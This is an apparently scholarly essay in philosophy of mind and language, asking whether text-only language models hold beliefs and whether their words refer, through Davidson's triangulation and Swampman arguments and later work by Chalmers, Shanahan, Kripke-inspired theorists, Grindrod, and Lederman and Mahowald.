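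Only the selection condition is plainly about the past. The randomly written file would fail it, but its internal states would have the same effects and the same structure as the trained model's. Whether those states carry information depends on how we define carrying information. They would correlate with the topics of users' questions just as the trained model's do. But Dretske's account depends on the information a state carried while the system was learning, and this file never learned anything.

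A disposition to act concerns what a system would do, so identical files must have the same dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions of the right kind. A coding agent can divide a task into steps, test its code and change its plan when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by the agent's beliefs and desires. But small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a lot, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varying answers.

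One of their examples uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. As the proposer, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the other role, presumably because the earlier round was still in its input. If so, a fresh copy given the same text would have made the same offers without having played before. Saved notes from earlier conversations would also affect the model because they are in its present input, whether or not the events they describe took place.

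### Which facts fix a model's attitudes?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to be able to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its inner workings. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the system's beliefs, desires and intentions. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

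Chalmers starts from a question that the philosopher David Lewis asked in 1974. Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, how could we work out what he believes, desires and means? For an artificial neural network, Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones. He includes the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment. A randomly written file and a trained one therefore differ in their history, which he allows may matter. He contrasts Lewis with Davidson, who he says lets an interpreter use only behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Davidson in much the same way. This description fits Davidson's early account of interpretation but leaves out the history that he later required.

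How much the history matters depends on what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of this. According to principles of use, a state represents cats if it leads the system to do things directed at cats, such as talking about them. Identical files can't differ in this respect. According to principles of information, a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. The randomly written file fails this test if the relevant conditions are those during training, but it may pass if they are present conditions. Chalmers thinks that information works better for perception and use for abstract concepts such as addition. A theory that combined them in this way might deny the randomly written file thoughts about cats but allow it, and perhaps a new Swampman, thoughts about sums.

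Chalmers offers three ways to deal with externalism. Researchers could include facts about the environment in their starting data, record only narrow contents, or, when they lack the facts, replace a word such as "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The descriptions would often be good enough in practice, but it isn't obvious where "here" is for a language model. If someone carried the Twin Earth file to a computer on Earth, the liquid around the computer would be H2O, but "water" in the books used to train the model would have referred to XYZ. To decide which liquid the description picks out, we would have to decide whether the file's past counts, which the description was supposed to let us avoid.

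He also suggests that researchers could attribute "generalized" attitudes to a system without settling whether it has a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it registers one temperature and aims at another. Identical files would share generalized attitudes, which may be all anyone needs to predict what a model will do. Davidson could accept that the files have these attitudes without granting that either file believes anything.

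### What the past explains

Suppose a model's training text ends at a certain date, and the model answers questions about events up to that date well and questions about later events badly. Its randomly written double has the same gap. We can explain why the trained model's gap begins where it does, and someone who knew the date could have predicted it without asking the model any questions. More generally, a trained model often gets things right because training fitted its weights to texts by people who had found out about the world, whereas its double gets the same things right by coincidence.

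A model's history can also help explain what counts as an error by the model. If both files output "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the sentence is false in either case, but whether the model has failed at something it was supposed to do is a further question. Pretraining adjusted the trained model's weights to predict what writers tended to put next. If many of them wrote "Sydney", the model did well by that standard. If raters later marked down false answers, it fell short of what post-training rewarded. Different stages of a model's history may therefore supply different standards, and not all of them are standards of truth. The randomly written file has no training history, so the only standards for it are those its users apply.

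Stich could agree with nearly all of this. He notes that facts which play no part in explaining a creature's behaviour may still explain how it came to be in its current state. A model's past explains its weights, which together with the input explain its output. A missing history therefore can't make a model less capable or less dangerous. If the trained model would help someone write a computer virus, so would its double, and a company deciding whether to release them would have to treat them alike.

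The past's explanatory value also doesn't show that belief requires a past. Jones was right about prime numbers only because his informant had guessed correctly, so we said that he had a belief but not knowledge. Someone could say the same of the randomly written file when it gives the right capital for France. History would then be required for knowledge but not for belief. Davidson would answer that Jones had learned what numbers are, so he had a belief that could turn out to be true by luck, whereas nothing in the file's past connects its word "France" with France. That answer depends on his argument that thought requires past contact with things, and we can't settle whether that argument is right by comparing the two files' behaviour.

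## Do a text-only model and its users share a world in the way Davidson requires?

Davidson also doubted that a machine's answers could show whether it thinks. "Turing's Test" starts from the game Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator sits at two terminals, one connected to a woman and the other to a computer, and types questions to find out which is which. The woman tries to help him, and the computer is programmed to mislead him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator in five minutes.

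### Davidson's two changes to the test

Davidson points out that anything could take Turing's test. Even a pebble, wired up so that it never replied, would get a score, and perhaps not a bad one, since the interrogator might take it for "an especially truculent woman". A program can also do well by using tricks. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), recalls a 1991 contest in which a program called PC Therapist used whimsical replies, many of which made no sense, to convince five of the ten judges that it was human.

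So Davidson removes the woman from Turing's test and has the interrogator question a single object to decide whether it is thinking. He prefers this version partly because something might think and still be easy to tell apart from a person.

Suppose the object gives sensible answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers, but it might be someone else's thought. A person could be typing the replies, though the organisers could rule that out by truthfully telling the interrogator that the object works on its own. Even then, a programmer who had connected words with things might have given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case the answers have a meaning, because the programmer understood English, but the object doesn't mean anything by them.

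This description fits a language model surprisingly well. The model's rules for connecting words came from training rather than from a programmer, but the people who wrote the training text mostly understood what they were writing. The model's answers therefore depend on a great deal of human thought, whether or not the model itself thinks.

Davidson then changes the test again, bringing the object into the open so that the interrogator can watch how its responses depend on "mutually observed events, changes, and objects" as well as on his questions. The object's body now matters, and Davidson denies that there is the fairly sharp line Turing wanted to draw between physical and intellectual abilities, because the object must be able to respond to many of the things the interrogator can notice. It need not have our sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people.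 But large differences in perception, size or movement would limit both communication and thought. Davidson suggests treating thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

Passing this test for a short time would not be enough either. The man who grew up among cogs responds to dogs as we do, but his word "dog" applies to cogs. Davidson uses the example to make a point about a computer whose program and sensors make it answer "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Someone who knew about dogs presumably set it up, but if the computer has never encountered a dog, Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything by the sentence. He still allows that an artefact might think, but a human interpreter would have to be able to understand it, and he thinks this requires it to resemble a person physically in important ways and to have an appropriate history.

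Akoğlan applies the essay to large language models and concludes only that it is hard to tell whether they can think. She argues that even if everyone agreed that they had passed Turing's test, the question would stay open until we could observe them in a world they share with us. This describes the interrogator's position well, but unlike him, we know how engineers train a text-only model and what it can respond to. If thought requires a shared world and the model doesn't have one, Davidson should conclude that it doesn't think, not merely that we can't tell.

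### Shanahan's pot

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued on similar grounds that simple chatbots did not really have beliefs. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says it's Burundi. She asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Unlike the chatbot, Bob understands that Alice wants to find something out, and he can check his answer by looking for himself, consulting a book or arguing it out with someone. Humans can "triangulate" on reality in this way, Shanahan wrote, whereas a network that predicts tokens has nothing to measure its words against. Even with the software that turns it into a chatbot, it "does not inhabit the world we human language-users share". In a note he mentions Davidson's similar argument about whether belief is possible without language, though his own question was what else is needed before a sentence can express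 a belief.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his earlier work was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He rejects the view, which some readers attributed to him, that a language model can't have beliefs because it is just a token predictor. He thinks the word's original use is in situations where people find something out and adjust what they do and say. For example, a person who is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. As systems gain vision, tools and bodies, he thinks we can talk about their beliefs with fewer caveats.

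A person who is ill in bed can't go and look into the pot either, but she can still wonder whether it is full because she has looked into other pots. A text-only model has never been able to look into any pot, and this is the difference that matters for Davidson.

### Three possible triangles

Davidson's story about a child learning "table" suggests four requirements. The child and her father respond to the same thing in the world, they group things in similar ways, and each responds to the other's responses. Once they can talk, each also knows that the other has the same thing in mind. Fish and monkeys can meet the first three requirements, but Davidson thinks this mutual awareness requires language.

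A text-only model's possible partners are the people who use it, the people who rate its outputs and the people who wrote its training text.

Suppose Ana types, "Something small and grey just ran behind my chair. What is it?" The model replies that it is probably a mouse. If there is a mouse, it caused Ana's message, and it affected the model's reply only through that message. If the grey thing had been a sock and she had typed the same words, the model would have assigned the same probabilities to its possible replies. The child, by contrast, sees the table for herself, and can still see it when her father gets it wrong. In Ana's case, a single line runs from the mouse through her to the model, so there are no two lines that meet at the mouse.

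A vet on the telephone also knows about this mouse only through Ana, and nobody would deny that the vet is thinking about it. So two speakers don't both need contact with everything they discuss. But the vet has handled other mice. Davidson requires shared contact only in the simplest cases, on which he thinks the rest depend, and a text-only model has never had such contact with any mouse.

The model does much better at grouping. If Ana describes a stool, a low bench and a piano and asks which of them are tables, it will probably sort them as she would, and it can discuss the borderline cases. This is the problem of width, which Verheggen thinks speakers solve by talking things over. The model's success here doesn't show that it meets her version of the condition, because the problem of distance returns. She dismissed that problem on the grounds that even a lone creature can walk round a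 table and touch it, which a text-only model can't do. Its exchanges with Ana don't settle whether its word "table" is about tables or about how people write about tables.

Ana and the model do respond to each other's responses. If she adds that the grey thing has a price tag, the model will probably stop suggesting mice. But its weights normally stay the same during a conversation, so the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the model's input. A child still has what she learned from a conversation after it ends.

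It is harder to say whether Ana and the model are aware of having the same thing in mind. In 2022, Shanahan wrote that a simple question-answering system didn't know there was a person asking the questions. A current chatbot may ask which chair Ana means, or point out that she has confused two things, which looks like keeping track of what she is thinking. A sceptic will reply that attentive people write like this and that the model has learned to produce similar text. To decide between these descriptions, we would already have to know whether the model has thoughts, which is what the requirement was supposed to help us find out.

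Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't be cooperative partners in conversation because we don't owe them a certain kind of respect. Cooperative speakers show each other this respect, he thinks, by caring about getting things right for each other, and we ought to respect those who respect us. But anyone who thinks a model might be cooperative will doubt that we owe it no such respect. Davidson's requirement is also weaker than Almotahari's, since two enemies trading insults can understand each other. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("Structure, Intentions and Speech Automatisms"), suggests that human speech, too, sometimes runs on automatic habits that supply whatever would naturally come next.

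The raters come closer to the father's role. When a rater marks down the answer that mice lay eggs, training makes similar answers less likely. After many rounds, the model's outputs fit the rater's groupings better. But only text connects the model with the rater, while the child can see her father and the table at the same time. A rating changes the model's weights but never appears in its input, where the model could question or answer it.

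Shanahan compares a model trained on human ratings to one trained on ordinary text plus a large number of texts written by the raters. If that comparison is right, the ratings add no contact with mice. He also imagines a model that learns from ratings alone. It begins by producing random strings, and a huge number of raters favour any that contain a phrase such as "the cat". After an enormously long time, it writes as well as an ordinary model. This is rather like the babbling child who learns to say "table", except that the father praises the child when there is a table in front of her, whereas these raters favour "the cat" whether or not there is a cat. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that produced it. Davidson can't accept this, because he thinks the process helps to determine what the words mean.

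The people who wrote the training text did have contact with mice. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence *m* in a collection of text as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on *x*, what the members of a society have sensed, and *a*, what they have done. A model that learns to predict the text would then be learning indirectly about what people's shared experience of the world has produced.

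The same mathematics also shows what gets lost. The model approximates *p*(*m*), the overall probability of each sentence, which averages over everything people have sensed and done. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One diarist writes "Wet today" on 27 of the rainy days and 3 of the dry ones. Another uses the same words for days when she mops the floor, and writes them on 9 rainy days and 21 dry ones. The sentence appears 30 times in each diary, so its probability on any given day is 0.3 in both, but only the first diarist's words keep track of the rain. Real text contains more clues, since the first diarist will also mention umbrellas. But the model receives those clues as further sentences, again without the weather that prompted them. (Whether its words could still inherit their reference from the diarist's is a separate question.)

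Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses a different argument of Davidson's to defend the idea that a language model is linked to the world through the people who wrote its training text. M. Beatrice Fazi had proposed that a model builds a coherent world of its own, cut off from ours. Davidson had argued in 1974 that we can't make sense of a language wholly untranslatable into our own, because we would have no reason to call it a language. Denson adds that we can recognize a chatbot's mistakes only because most of what it writes concerns the same things we talk about. He concludes that its sentences are about the one world there is, and that those writers serve as its senses.

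This argument is persuasive about what the sentences mean to their readers. But Denson sets aside whether the model believes anything, while Davidson's interpreter works out what a speaker means from the sentences the speaker holds true. A printed encyclopedia is also about our world, and its authors also supplied the contact with things. Most of the people who wrote the training text also don't respond to the model's responses, since many died before it existed and the others don't know it was trained on their work.

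The table shows how the three triangles compare.

| Triangle | Same thing in the world | Similar groupings | Responses to each other | Mutual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, user and mouse | Only through the user | Yes, for things in descriptions | Yes, during a conversation | Disputed |
| Model, rater and output | The text, but not the mice | Increasingly, through training | Yes, during training | No |
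| Model, authors and mouse | Only through the authors | Largely | Almost never | No |

Combining the triangles doesn't solve the problem. The user can reply, and the authors have encountered mice, but the model and another speaker never each encounter a mouse and then compare what they found. Astapova-Vyazmina (2026), in *Тріангуляція Девідсона та штучний інтелект* ("Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence"), warns that AI may remain a "semantic zombie" without a history of causal connection with a shared world. She thinks that real subjectivity requires a history of interaction with people. Chatbots have some history of that kind, so interaction alone can't be enough. It would have to concern things that both sides can encounter.

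### Poems, programs and proofs

A text-only model can encounter texts. Suppose Ana pastes in a poem and asks whether it has fourteen lines. She reads the poem on her screen and the model receives it as tokens, so the same poem causes both of their responses. Neither has to rely on the other's description. If either miscounts, the other can check the poem and correct the mistake. The poem reaches them in different forms, but this matters no more than the fact that different light reaches the child and her father.

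By Davidson's own standard, a text-only model can share a little with its users. Ana and the model can both encounter the sentence "There is a mouse behind the chair", but only Ana can encounter the mouse. Computer code is a mixed case because they can both inspect a program, but a model that can't run it has to rely on Ana's report of what happens when she does.

Mathematical proofs make the best case for the model, because they involve no object, such as a mouse, that it would need to see. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the AI of his employer, Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib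 communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Claude isn't strictly a text-only model, but a proof in Lean is entirely text.

A mathematician and a model can read the same lines of Lean and respond to each other's attempts. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If a mathematician objects to a step and a model defends it, they seem to be disputing the same claim, which Davidson thought monkeys couldn't do.

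Lean also gives a reason to doubt Davidson's claim that a creature can learn the difference between being right and seeming right only from another speaker. It rejects an invalid step, however convincing, without taking part in a conversation. Davidson could answer that the model must also grasp that it was wrong, not just produce different lines after a rejection. But a model that traces a failure to one faulty step and repairs the argument is doing much the same as Arthur, the superdog who worked out why his metal wouldn't soften.

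It is harder to say what connects the proof with prime numbers. Prime numbers don't cause anything, so they can't be the common cause of anybody's responses. The lines of Lean can be a common cause, but the Riemann hypothesis isn't about them. A defender of the model could say that mathematics doesn't require a common cause, since otherwise human mathematicians couldn't think about prime numbers either. Davidson could reply that people learn about numbers by counting things such as fingers and sheep, which connects their mathematics indirectly with the world, whereas the text-only model has only read about counting them.

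The proof's validity doesn't settle the matter. Shanahan noted that logic works the same way whatever the words are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. He therefore found it harder to say whether language models reason than whether they have beliefs. In 2022 he attributed their correct reasoning to imitation of well-formed arguments in the training text or the prompt. Imitation of style may explain part of a new proof, but there was no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Still, Lean accepts all 17 million lines, and nobody thinks that Lean believes the Riemann hypothesis. Crediting Claude with that belief therefore requires more than a valid proof, such as evidence from how it chose a strategy or what it can explain about the result.

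In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson warns against crediting a computer with thought because it is good at one task, such as "finding proofs of theorems". He argues that playing chess requires wanting to win, which requires a general idea of winning, of rules and of games. A computer may tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it doesn't know this if it doesn't know what a flight is or where Turin is. This objection was strong against the computers of 1990, but it is much weaker against a model that can write proofs and also answer questions about flights, Turin and the days of the week. Davidson accepted that one could in principle add all this information to a computer. He would still object that a text-only model learned about flights and cities without any contact with them.

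### Kuczynski on Plato and prime numbers

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, thinks this last objection confuses what it takes to have certain concepts with what it takes to be rational. He imagines that a sandstorm happens to assemble Robo-John, which answers every question just as a man called John would. Kuczynski agrees that when Robo-John utters "Plato was wise", it isn't referring to Plato, because it has no causal connection with him. But he denies that this shows Robo-John can't think at all.

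He compares it with a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as yours but has no contact with the things that normally cause it. This brain can't think about Plato or water. Kuczynski argues that it can still dream, and that it has the concept of a leg, since that only requires knowing what legs do. If someone put it into a body, it would be as good at mathematics as you are. A disembodied duplicate of Einstein's brain would lack his thoughts about particular things, but it would not be stupid.

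On Kuczynski's account, the thought that Socrates was bald involves Socrates himself, so having it requires a causal connection with him. The thought that *something* with pointed ears is chasing *something* with floppy ears doesn't involve any particular cat or dog. A thought that involved no particular physical things, and no kinds of physical thing such as water, would require no causal connection to anything. He thinks the principles of mathematics and logic are probably like this. He leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks, but claims that if it doesn't, its lack of causal connections is not the reason.

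Some of Kuczynski's examples are weaker than others. Someone who dreams about unicorns has probably seen horses and horns, so dreams don't show what a thinker could do without past contact with the world. And Davidson would say that the brain in the vat, like Swampman, only seems to have the concept of a leg. Kuczynski also takes Davidson to hold that concepts *consist* in causal connections, though he admits in a note that Davidson may never say so explicitly. Davidson's view is less strict, since he allows that people who have only read about guanacos can have beliefs about them.

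To refute Davidson, then, Kuczynski needs concepts that don't depend, even indirectly, on direct contact, and mathematical concepts are the best candidates. If he is right about them, a text-only model might have thoughts about prime numbers but none about mice. That would be understandable, because a text can contain an entire proof but can only describe a mouse.

But Kuczynski doesn't discuss Davidson's argument that only communication gives a creature the concept of error. If that argument is sound, a brain that has spent its whole existence alone in a vat has no beliefs about prime numbers either. A model that argues with a mathematician about a step in a proof comes closer to meeting Davidson's requirement, because it has someone to disagree with.

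## Can a model's words refer because its training text was written by people?

Several philosophers argue that a model's words refer to, or stand for, rain, mice and people because the words of the people who wrote its training text did. The diarist who wrote "Wet today" had seen the rain. A model trained on her diary has never encountered rain, but it got the word "wet" from her and from many other people who had.

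This claim is easily confused with two bolder ones, that the model means something by its words and that it thinks. The words on a road sign that reads "Bridge closed" have a meaning and concern a particular bridge. The council that put up the sign means something by them, but the sign doesn't, and nobody supposes that the sign thinks. Similarly, a model's outputs could have meaning even if both bolder claims are false. Davidson holds that only a thinker can mean something by its words, but most of the recent dispute is about whether the outputs have meaning at all.

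### How a name spreads

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the standard account of how people refer to things they have never encountered. In a passage that Koch quotes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A man who heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace can refer to Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist and couldn't tell him apart from another, Murray Gell-Mann.

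Koch adapts one of Kripke's arguments against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In Koch's example, Martha has lived for years on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Although the only thing she has heard about Obama is false, she is still asking about him when she asks other people whether it is true.

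Kripke adds that a person who learns a name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference as that speaker. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, his use of the name isn't part of the chain that leads back to the emperor.

Putnam and Burge apply a similar idea to general words such as "elm" and "arthritis", which people can use to talk about elms and arthritis because they rely on experts.

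### Two arguments that models inherit reference

In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this picture to language models. They argue that a model's inputs "are not bare strings of symbols" (quoted in Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism*, 2025), because the strings have histories that connect them with the things people used them to talk about. They are replying to the argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and nothing in a string determines what it refers to.

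Mandelkern and Linzen's main example is Luke, who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, although he has never met Peano and knows nothing else about him. If Luke can refer to Peano this easily, a model's lack of experience can't be what prevents its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that a word's history may be enough for it to refer. They leave open whether a model can have the intention that Kripke requires.

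Koch tries to show that a model doesn't need the intention Kripke describes for the names in its output to refer. To make his task harder, he assumes that models have no mental states, and he leaves aside whether the model itself refers to anyone. He argues that people mostly use names automatically, so once someone has learned a name, it should be enough that she doesn't decide to use it differently. When she first learns it, however, something has to link her future use to earlier use. An intention provides this link in people, and Koch thinks a model's design can provide it instead, because engineers build models to use words as the training text used them. He accepts that someone could build a system that departed from human usage, but current models are not like that.

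However, if a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what to feed him, the chatbot will probably recommend ants and termites. This use of the name departs from the training text, but it doesn't undermine Koch's argument, because he allows that a chatbot can also pick up a name from a user for the length of a conversation.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans raised a more serious difficulty for Kripke. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Europeans mistakenly applied it to the island, though they intended to use the name as others did. Evans concluded that a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed a similar rule for AI systems, based on the information those systems receive in training.

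Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A defender can answer that only information relevant to this use of the name counts, including the customer's account details. This seems right, but it means that a word's history in the training text isn't enough to determine its reference without the context.

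### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag argues that history can't ground reference even for human speakers. He starts from the idea that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite something that made the difference. Suppose John has paresis, which develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis, and two of his acquaintances, who never had syphilis, don't. John's syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though it didn't make paresis certain.

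History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because XYZ has played no part in how people there use the word. But history doesn't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people have dealt with water they have dealt with oxygen too.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle what "water" refers to, since they might use the word only for pure H2O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory, what they count as water varies with the job. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one studying the effects of isotopes may not. We would probably have to mention speakers' beliefs and abilities to explain which of these uses everyone else defers to, and the appeal to history was meant to avoid that.

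This is Davidson's problem of width again, with water and oxygen in place of tables and tables-or-pianos.

However, a model's words might refer even if this objection is right. Something made people's word "water" refer to H2O rather than oxygen, perhaps their natural ways of grouping things or their conversations about doubtful cases. When Luke borrowed the name "Peano", he didn't have to settle again what it refers to. A model that borrows "water" might likewise inherit its reference from earlier speakers. So Ostertag gives a good reason to think that history doesn't create reference, but he doesn't show that history can't pass it on. The comparison with Luke doesn't answer his other point, that Kripke's chain runs through people who intend to follow one another's usage. He accepts that a model's words could refer if models had such intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require them,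 but he doubts either is true.

### Sita's bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that every meaningful use of a word requires intentions. Suppose Sita believes that a flying mammal is stuck in the window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, the meaning of "bat" here depends on Sita's intention, even though another reading would make her sentence true.

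They find the same dependence in pronouns, in words such as "tall", and in words whose meaning differs between places. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. Since any set of marks has endless possible interpretations, they conclude that a use of an expression has meaning only if its producer has suitable beliefs and intentions. These needn't be conscious. Sita only needs separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, one of which leads her to speak. They argue that a model has nothing comparable, so its outputs are meaningless. Readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them.

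Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from someone else. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing whether it is the animal or a cricket bat, and reports that someone said so, her word means whatever the first speaker meant. They think this is rare among people. Such borrowing could be normal for a model, but Sita is repeating one speaker, whereas a model's use of "bat" derives from zoologists, cricketers and many others. The model therefore needs some way to distinguish these uses.

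Language models first encode "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning it has. Part of the case against models rests on this, but it is true only of the first step. As Jumbly Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, current models then replace each word's vector with a weighted mixture of that vector and the ones around it. In a toy version, each vector has two numbers, the first high for words connected with animals and the second for words connected with sport. Suppose "bat" starts as (0.5, 0.5), "cave" as (1, 0) and "wicket" as (0, 1). If the mixture gives "bat" a weight of 0.6 and its neighbour 0.4, then "bat" becomes (0.7, 0.3) near "cave" and (0.3, 0.7) near "wicket". Real vectors have far more numbers, without such neat labels, but they are mixed in the same way. So a model can have different internal states for the two uses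 of "bat", and these states affect what it writes next.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such states reflect only which words appear near "bat" and have nothing to do with bats. That answer would shift the problem from ambiguity to whether a model's internal states are about anything, which may depend on what its training selected those states to do.

They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistical patterns, models trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They take this to show that a model isn't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept the example, because it works like the two libraries on Earth and Twin Earth. But it does show that the weights alone could not make a model's outputs English rather than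 English*.

### A sentence in Swahili

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that a model's words refer but rejects his argument for it. Koch claimed that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Green points out that a person may call a beach ball red because she sees it, which a text-only model can't do, and that a person can use words to apologise, which Koch doesn't claim a model can do. Koch could give up the phrase, since Martha refers to Obama even though she doesn't use his name in just the same way as his mother did.

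Green relies instead on the idea of a phatic act, which he takes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. A speaker performs one by uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Someone can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and he may have said something true without knowing what he said. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not form words. Green argues that models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so their words carry their usual meanings. The argument applies to names and also to words that don't name anything, such as "not" and "every".

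Green also finds a mistake in the common argument that a model's text has no meaning because the model has no communicative intent. What a speaker is trying to get across is distinct from what her words mean, so a lack of communicative intent doesn't prove that the words lack meaning. This seems right, and it also applies to some of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about Sita. Her listeners might distinguish the animal she had in mind from what her sentence could correctly describe.

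But sensitivity to grammar can't fully explain why a model's output belongs to English rather than English*, because the two languages have the same grammar. The output belongs to English because the model learned from text by English speakers. So Green also needs the history of the words, though he doesn't need Koch's account of how each name goes back to its bearer.

### Meaningful words without a mind behind them

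Grindrod separates the question of what gives a mental state its content from the question of what makes a use of language meaningful. He doubts that training gives language models contentful mental states, but he thinks their outputs can be meaningful because a speaker uses a language that other people have already established. As the philosopher Emma Borg has argued, speakers' intentions may have been needed to establish a convention without being needed each time someone follows it.

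Grindrod supports this with two theories of language. Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of what he called a naming practice, the body of information that a community associates with a name. Producers deal with the thing itself and add what they learn, and consumers rely on them. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and on Grindrod's view a text-only model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that even a consumer must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he has to explain otherwise which Aristotle a given sentence is about. One suggestion he mentions is that later sentences can help settle it.

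The second theory Grindrod uses is Millikan's, on which speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it, because doing so has been useful to both. A particular use of "bat" belongs to this history of use if the word's usefulness helps to explain why someone or something produced it. That usefulness doesn't explain why an ant happens to trace the letters B-A-T in sand. Grindrod thinks it does help to explain a model's output, because the model has picked up the patterns that people's purposes left in the training text.

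On either theory, the model depends on people who have dealt with the world. A human consumer of the name "Aristotle" is also a producer for her friends' names, but a text-only model is never a producer. Grindrod accepts this, and it is consistent with his claim that the model's words are meaningful, but it leaves him with no quick way to show that the model has thoughts.

The nonsite.org essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces reference to the people who designed the model. Its author and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the message is for one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The bank's general purposes and the form that the customer filled in determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature because its designers built it to do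 so. The essay argues that ChatGPT's answers can be true or false for the same reason, not because ChatGPT has joined the causal chains of name use that Kripke described. It treats the training text merely as data about sequences of words.

The essay cites ChatGPT's own account of how it works to support this last point, which is weak evidence because ChatGPT can't observe its own training. The appeal to designers also has a more general problem, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's words referred to anything.

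### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald take up an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a library or a printing press. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make them. Their reference derives from what the biographer wrote.

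Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain this with a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took the name from one source and the structure from another. A program that draws single words at random also produces words that refer, but it forms a readable sentence only rarely and by accident. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model resembles the first program, because training on intelligible text leads it to produce intelligible text. On this account, the meaning of the model's outputs can be wholly derivative, even if the model has no beliefs.

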